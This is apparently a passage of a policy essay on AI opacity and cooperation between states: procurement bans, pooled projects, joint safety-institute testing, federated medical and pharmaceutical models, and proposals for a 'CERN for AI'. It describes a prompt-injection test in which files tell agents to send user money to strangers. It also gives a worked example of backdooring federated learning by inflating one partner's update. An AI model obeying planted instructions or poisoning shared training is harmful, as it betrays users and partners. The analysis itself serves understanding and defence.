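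Germany would give up some capability and might not get a more transparent model in return. A German company might reduce the secrecy around its system by letting the government see more of its code and records, but the source gave national control of data as the reason.

The other fear is that an American supplier, or the American government, could stop the service, which would not require hidden code. The supplier can close the customer's account if the model runs on the supplier's computers. If the model runs on the customer's computers, the supplier can still withhold updates, spare parts or the engineers who keep it working. The American government can also forbid the sale, as it did with Anthropic's Mythos and Fable.

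In October, after disruptions to Ukraine's Starlink satellite internet, Palantir promised that NATO's AI system had no "kill switch" (Euronews, 2026, *Palantir vows NATO AI system has no 'kill switch' after Starlink row*). Inspectors with access to the software could test that promise, but not whether Palantir will still be supplying updates in five years or whether a future US president will let it. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, has called European officials reckless for turning away from American technology (Oren, 2026, *Palantir's clash with Europe exposes the limits of technological sovereignty*).

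DeepSeek's weights are safer than a hosted American model in one respect. A government that has downloaded them can keep running that version for as long as it has the chips, whatever Beijing decides.

The U.S. government has also clashed with a domestic supplier. The Defense Department spent months arguing with Anthropic over the limits the company set on the use of its model Claude. President Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, as Polsinelli's *Executive Branch Targets Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk* describes. The two sides disagreed about who should decide what the model could do, so even a perfect explanation of its weights wouldn't have settled the dispute.

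### Comparing the cases

| System and buyer | How opaque it was | Relation between the states | Main stated reason | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei 5G equipment, Britain | Inspectors could read the source code | Wary, and getting worse | US sanctions would make new equipment harder to check | Accepted with limits, then banned |
| DeepSeek's app, US civilian agencies | Runs on the company's computers | Rivals | Data could reach the Chinese government | Banned |
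| DeepSeek's weights in other products, US civilian agencies | Anyone can download and test them | Rivals | Possible malware and security flaws | Banned |
| Maven, NATO headquarters | Proprietary | Allies, under strain | Better use of military data | Bought |
| Palantir's software, Germany | Proprietary | Allies, under strain | National control of data | Left off the shortlist |

Relations between the states predict these outcomes better than opacity does, though not perfectly, since NATO and Germany reached different decisions about the same American company. The most useful comparison is between DeepSeek's app and its weights, because they involve the same two governments and differ only in openness, which did not affect the ban.

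Three well-known cases can disprove a claim that states always behave in a certain way, but they can't show how often opacity matters. They also leave out the projects most likely to support Vasile. If two friendly governments quietly dropped a plan for a joint targeting model because neither could check the other's work, there would be no ban to report and perhaps no public record. The stakes in most of these cases were also lower than in his examples. An agency risks less by using a chatbot to summarize documents than by relying on AI to recognize enemy aircraft.

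A government's stated reasons for accepting or refusing a foreign AI system may not be its real ones. It can give a technical reason to avoid admitting that it gave way to an ally or wanted to protect its own companies, which would make opacity look more important than it was. Stated reasons can also make opacity look less important than it was. An official who privately fears a hidden function in DeepSeek's weights has no proof of one, but can easily prove that the company's servers are in China, and so may write an order about data.

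## When states pool AI projects and what stops them

Governments that won't buy each other's AI may still be willing to build some together. Vasile writes that a trust deficit fuelled by black-box systems increasingly cripples AI projects between countries, although he doesn't name one that it has stopped. Harack and colleagues, the Oxford verification team, reach almost the opposite conclusion. They call agreements to pool AI resources "highly verifiable", and of the six agreements they rated, this was the only one they judged verifiable today without qualification.

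### What a shared institution shows its members

A state that gives chips to a partner may never learn what the partner does with them. If both states put their chips into a shared data centre, each can appoint board members, read the accounts and send engineers to work there. The Oxford team argues that international institutions are usually designed to give members enough information to show that nobody is misusing their contributions.

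Members would still have to verify that each state delivers what it promised, that the project follows its own rules on building and using AI, and that nobody diverts its resources. Diversion is probably the hardest to rule out. An auditor will notice if 500 chips go missing, but an engineer who takes a copy of the project's model weights leaves the originals in place. The Oxford team would therefore put verifiable controls on the staff and computers, as well as the data centres, of a project that builds AI for cyber defence.

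Pooling could also make the rest of a state's AI easier to check. A state that moves 60,000 of its 100,000 chips into a joint project leaves inspectors only 40,000 to account for at home. The state also looks less threatening, because it can't easily take the 60,000 back.

None of this quite answers Vasile, because an audit of chips and money can't show whether the finished model contains a hidden function.

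The Oxford team's "yes" also applies to its mildest example, a project with a shared goal such as the UN's development targets. The team describes a much more ambitious version, in which states would develop the most dangerous kinds of AI only in a single joint project. That would require banning their development everywhere else, and the team doesn't think states can yet verify rules on what happens in data centres.

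### The Coal and Steel Community

Most pooled institutions have dealt with fairly low-stakes matters. The Oxford team cites the European Coal and Steel Community as an exception. In May 1950, the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed placing French and German coal and steel under a common authority. Both countries needed coal and steel to make weapons, so he thought this would make war between them "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible". France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty in 1951.

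Companies kept their mines and steelworks. The six governments pooled the market and gave the power to regulate it to a High Authority that didn't answer to any one of them. It could demand information from companies, send officials to check it, and fine companies that broke the rules. France could therefore routinely find out about German steel production without spying or taking the West German government's word for it.

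The precedent is encouraging, but by 1950 France and West Germany were former enemies on the same side of the Cold War. West Germany also had little to lose, since an international body already controlled the coal and steel of the Ruhr, its main industrial region. Britain, which had more independence to give up, declined to join.

The same six governments then tried to pool their armies. They signed a treaty in 1952, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954. French politicians objected to German rearmament and to losing control of their own forces. These objections had nothing to do with opacity, and a joint military AI project could easily run into similar ones.

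Steel is also easier to share safely than an AI model. Inspectors can weigh steel, and any that one country takes is no longer available to the others, whereas a member of an AI project can leave with a complete copy of the model and everything its engineers have learned.

### Testing models together

Governments have pooled their work most visibly in testing AI models that others built. AI safety institutes (AISIs) are government-backed bodies that test models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. In 2024, institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States formed a network (UK AISI, 2026), which does not include China.

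The network has published three joint exercises. In the first, held in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* reports that at least two of the tests were probably too easy to reveal differences between modern models. The institutes accepted this because they wanted to learn how to run a test together.

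This was useful because the early exercises showed that small changes in method could change the results a lot. If two governments tested the same model separately and got different scores, each might suspect the other of lying when they had only used different settings.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes the second exercise, which Singapore led in February 2025. The institutes tested whether safeguards that work in English also work in nine other languages, including Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts covering areas such as violent crime, privacy and attempts to trick a model into breaking its rules. Safeguards were slightly weaker in the other languages, but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results.

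The third exercise, in July 2025, tested AI agents. Some tasks were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent requests with a trap, such as a file with a hidden instruction to send the user's money to a stranger. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports that the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tasks. In their best languages, one agent reached about 57% and the other about 35%. The highest rates in the earlier exercise, which tested conversation, were around 99%.

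The institutes also had other AI models grade the agents. The models' grades differed from human reviewers' grades about 23% and 28% of the time, usually by being too lenient, so people still had to read the results. That gave the institutes a practical reason to cooperate, since few could have found reliable native speakers of all nine languages on staff.

Opacity didn't stop any of this work, since the testers only had to study what the models did. But the institutes also risked very little. They used mostly public test questions, and at least six of the seven models they examined had public weights. The reports on the second and third exercises don't show which model got which score, and the third doesn't name its models.

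### Who ran the tests

An institute can take part in a test without controlling it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compares what each member did in the three exercises. The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks for the third exercise, translated material into Kiswahili and checked the answers, but the reports don't record it running a model in any exercise. They don't record Canada running one either.

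Canada is rich, so poverty can't be the whole explanation. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents don't show whether either country wanted a larger role. The documents do show a drawback of this division of labour. The AI graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili, but the Kenyans, who were well placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili, had no control over the scoring tools.

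Two of the comparison's researchers, Adan and Robert Trager, also worked on the Oxford verification report. The comparison's findings complicate that report's optimism about pooling. A shared institution may tell all its members how it uses their contributions, but a member that can't repeat the work has to take the results largely on trust.

The United States didn't take part in the third exercise but remains in the network, where NIST (2026) says the U.S. institute "will continue to advocate for U.S. interests". Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after July 2025, though the network has since issued shared guidance on how to run evaluations.

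### What the institutes keep to themselves

Early access to a powerful model is the most valuable thing an institute can offer its partners. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, argues that Britain and the United States should not give the whole network this access. She recommends that they share testing standards, software and lessons about running an institute by default, and decide case by case about detailed test methods and the results of tests on released models. She advises withholding weights, trade secrets and the results of tests on unreleased models by default, though the two countries might share some of these with a close ally.

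One of her reasons is that an institute that leaks a company's secrets may lose the company's cooperation, which is often voluntary. Another is that a rival could use leaked weights to catch up. Even a description of a test can be dangerous, because testers have to find ways to draw out a model's harmful abilities, and a criminal could use the same methods. These reasons have little to do with opacity. This is a researcher's proposal, not official policy, but the three exercises stayed almost entirely within what she considers safe to share.

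Britain and the United States have cooperated more closely. In November 2024 they published results from separate but complementary tests they had run on an Anthropic model before its release, according to MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024).

That closeness proved fragile. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports that in September 2026 the Trump administration asked the two companies to withhold new models from the British institute until American authorities had reviewed them. Washington said it wanted to make sure the models were secure before partners received them. It reversed the policy in October after British lobbying. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, was asked how long the new arrangement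 would last. He said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The British institute is among the best in the world at examining opaque models, but in September it couldn't get access to them.

### Hospitals and drug companies

Vasile's medical example, in which Germany worries about an American model, is hypothetical, but hospitals have used federated learning across borders without sending patients' records abroad.

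Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, 20 institutions in North and South America, Europe and Asia trained a model to predict how much oxygen a patient would need. It used chest X-rays, blood tests and vital signs from about 16,000 cases. Dayan and colleagues reported in *Nature Medicine* in 2021 that it scored above 0.92 on average, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That was 16% better than the average for models that hospitals trained only on their own patients. The model also performed about as well when the hospitals shared only a quarter of their weight updates, which would give a snooping coordinator less information to exploit.

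A larger project dealt with glioblastoma, a rare and aggressive brain cancer. Pati and colleagues reported in *Nature Communications* in 2022 that 71 sites on six continents had trained a model on scans from 6,314 patients. The model was 33% better than one trained on public data at outlining the part of the tumour that surgeons try to remove.

According to Pati and colleagues, privacy law, data ownership, intellectual property, and the cost of moving and storing large files are obstacles to collecting the scans in one place. Federated learning avoids some of these, but the scans still need tedious preparation. Every site had to convert its scans to the same format, and experts had to mark the tumours by the same rules.

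Both models were neural networks that nobody could fully understand. The hospitals could tolerate this partly because they could check the results. A surgeon can compare the model's outline of a tumour with the scan, and within days a doctor knows whether a patient needed oxygen. But a commander can't check in peacetime how a targeting model will respond to an enemy's secret signal.

These projects also avoided much of the politics between states. Hospitals and universities made the decisions, and no foreign ministry had to approve the finished model.

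The European project MELLODDY is a closer real-world parallel to Vasile's fear that a shared model might memorize a company's chemical formulas. From 2019 to 2022, ten competing pharmaceutical companies trained models together using 2.6 billion confidential measurements on more than 21 million molecules. Each company kept the final part of its model private and shared only the part that all ten had in common. The partners had the platform audited for privacy and security, and all ten companies ended up with better models.

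So even competitors will pool their secrets if the system is designed well enough. But a drug company could have sued if another had stolen from it, whereas a state that discovers a partner has copied its intelligence data has no comparable legal recourse.

### A weakness in federated projects

Federated learning can make hidden functions easier to plant. The coordinator never sees the partners' data, so it can't look for poisoned examples.

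In the earlier example, three countries hold 50%, 30% and 20% of the records, and a weight starts at 0.30. If the smallest partner secretly wants to sabotage the model by moving that weight to 0.50, and the other two return 0.30, it can return 1.30, because 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 × 1.30 = 0.50. The saboteur submits a change five times as large as the one it wants, to make up for having only a 20% share of the average.

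In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), Bagdasaryan and colleagues showed that this works on whole models. A single attacker who took part in one round of training could immediately make the shared model perform a hidden task with 100% accuracy.

A coordinator who saw the figure of 1.30 might become suspicious, and could limit the size of every update. But to protect privacy, some projects combine the updates cryptographically, so the coordinator sees only the total. Partners in those projects then have to choose between hiding their data from each other and being able to spot a saboteur. This trade-off is the strongest support for Vasile in the medical cases, although none of the projects described here reported such an attack.

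### A "CERN for AI"

The most ambitious proposals would put researchers from many countries in one laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that European states founded in 1954. But people who call for a "CERN for AI" disagree about what it would do. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) identifies five concepts behind the phrase.

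CERN is difficult to compare with a shared AI laboratory because its founding convention keeps it out of work for military purposes and requires it to make its results generally available. This suits particle physics, because rivals can do little harm with results such as the mass of the Higgs boson. An AI laboratory that published everything would give its best models to its members' enemies. To avoid this, it would have to decide who could see what.

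Ursula von der Leyen, the President of the European Commission, adopted the phrase "CERN for AI" in February 2025, when she announced plans for €200 billion of investment in AI, part of it for very large data centres. She said Europe wanted to repeat CERN's success. Yet Switzerland, where CERN has its headquarters, might not be able to take part. Swissinfo's *Switzerland risks exclusion from Europe's 'CERN for AI'* reports that a Commission spokeswoman said the initiative was normally aimed at EU countries and the reference to CERN was symbolic. Although Switzerland has two leading technical universities and one of the world's most powerful supercomputers, its access depended on its relations with Brussels rather than on whether anyone could inspect a model.

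In June 2026 the European Commission chose a consortium led by the Italian company Domyn to build an open-source language model in all 24 official EU languages. According to aicentral's *Sovereign Compute*, the consortium can use up to 2.5% of the EU's shared supercomputing capacity for a year.

CERN agreed in October to develop a physics model with the French company Mistral. CNA's *CERN and Mistral partner to build Flare* reports that the partners gave no budget or timetable. Although CERN is involved, this is a scientific partnership with one company, not the international laboratory that campaigners want.

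### Seven countries and a new laboratory

The closest thing to such a laboratory is the European Future AI Initiative, which France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Luxembourg, Finland and Poland launched in Paris on 2 December 2026. The first five were also founders of the Coal and Steel Community.

Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI* reports that the seven states are setting up a consortium that will hold their computing resources and own a non-profit laboratory. The laboratory will hire researchers, choose projects and divide the computing time among them. It plans to work on models of the physical world and on tools for scientific research. Other states will be able to join the consortium.

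Private partners, including the American chipmaker AMD, have promised €800 million over five years, partly in computing time and engineering help instead of cash. The seven governments are considering contributing 100 million hours of chip time a year, enough to run about 11,400 chips continuously. If those chips were as fast as Nvidia's H100 and were all used to train one model, they could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is enough to train a large model, but it would leave none of the contributed chip time for anyone else.

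Money will be a serious constraint. The private contribution is €160 million a year, whereas Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026. The new laboratory says it will focus on research whose commercial benefits are too distant for most investors, which seems wise.

The founders have also left open the question of control. They want open science but also want to create companies from some of the results, and they haven't said what licences will cover the models and their weights, how much chip time each country will provide, or where the chips will be. A government that pays for a tenth of a model will want to know whether it can use the result freely, and whether a competitor in another member state can too.

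### Projects that would include rivals

All seven of these states belong to both the EU and NATO. Proposals that include rivals are much less advanced. In 2023, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, but no such body exists. It would develop advanced AI, and its members would share the benefits and ban such work everywhere else.

A joint AI project between the United States and China would require the United States to give up its lead, China to believe that no American company was continuing in secret, and both to accept that the other's engineers were learning from theirs. Opacity would also be an obstacle, because the members would be relying on a single, enormously powerful AI and none of them could be sure what it would do.

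Rivals have managed to share less dangerous technology. American and Russian crews kept running the International Space Station together after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Each side needed the other, because the Russian section provided most of the station's propulsion and the American section much of its power. But since 2011, American law has barred NASA from working directly with the Chinese government without special clearance, and China has built its own station. The technology was much the same in both cases, so the difference came from politics and how much each side needed the other.

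Rivalry between states can also disrupt a project with few secrets, such as CERN. CERN's scientists worked with Soviet colleagues during the Cold War, but the organization ended its cooperation agreement with Russia in November 2024 because of the war in Ukraine.

An older case fits Vasile's argument better. The United States considered giving Pakistan technology to keep its nuclear weapons secure. Pakistan's government worried that the technology might let the United States stop Pakistan from using the weapons, and Harack and colleagues note that no method available then could settle the question. This worry is very close to the fear of a hidden function. However, the opacity came from American secrecy, since engineers who have the design of a nuclear lock can fully understand it.

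### Sorting the obstacles

The table gives a rough judgement of how much each obstacle matters. "Later misuse" means the fear that a partner, or someone who steals the results from it, will use them to do harm.

| Project | Opacity | Secrecy | Data law | Money | Control over results | Later misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint tests by safety institutes | Small | Large | Small | Small | Large | Large |
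| Hospital models | Small | Small | Large | Some | Some | Small |
| Drug companies' models | Some | Large | Small | Some | Some | Some |
| European Future AI Initiative | Small | Some | Small | Large | Large | Some |
| Single world laboratory | Large | Large | Small | Large | Large | Large |

Opacity matters most in the project with the highest stakes and the least trust between partners. A joint targeting model, which the table doesn't include, would probably also score high. The closest real example is the submarine-hunting software that the AUKUS countries developed together.

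### Whether building together reduces opacity

Vasile mostly imagines one state handing a finished model to another. Partners who build a model together, by contrast, can see which data went in, who changed the code and which tests the model failed. If American officers had helped assemble the British sonobuoy recordings, they would have known which classes of submarine were missing. Joint work can therefore remove much of the opacity caused by secrecy. It can also reduce the opacity caused by lack of expertise, since a smaller country's engineers learn by working alongside a larger country's.

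It can't make the weights readable, so a jointly built detector could still surprise its makers at sea.

Sharing a project also gives more people the chance to interfere. Suppose seven states share a project, and each independently has a 1% chance of planting a hidden function. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.99⁷, or about 6.8%. Partners can lower this risk by watching each other, for example by requiring staff from two other countries to approve every new batch of training data. A state that buys a finished model from one supplier faces only that supplier's 1% risk, but it usually has no such rule.

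How much a country benefits from joining a shared AI project depends on what it is allowed to do in it. A country that only translates test questions or pays part of the electricity bill learns little about the model. To judge the model for itself, it needs a copy of the weights, the training records, and enough chips and skilled staff to repeat some of the work.

These rights are much easier to agree on at the start of a project, because nobody can reconstruct records that the project never kept. The European Future AI Initiative hasn't yet trained a model or settled its licences, so its seven members can still include these rights.
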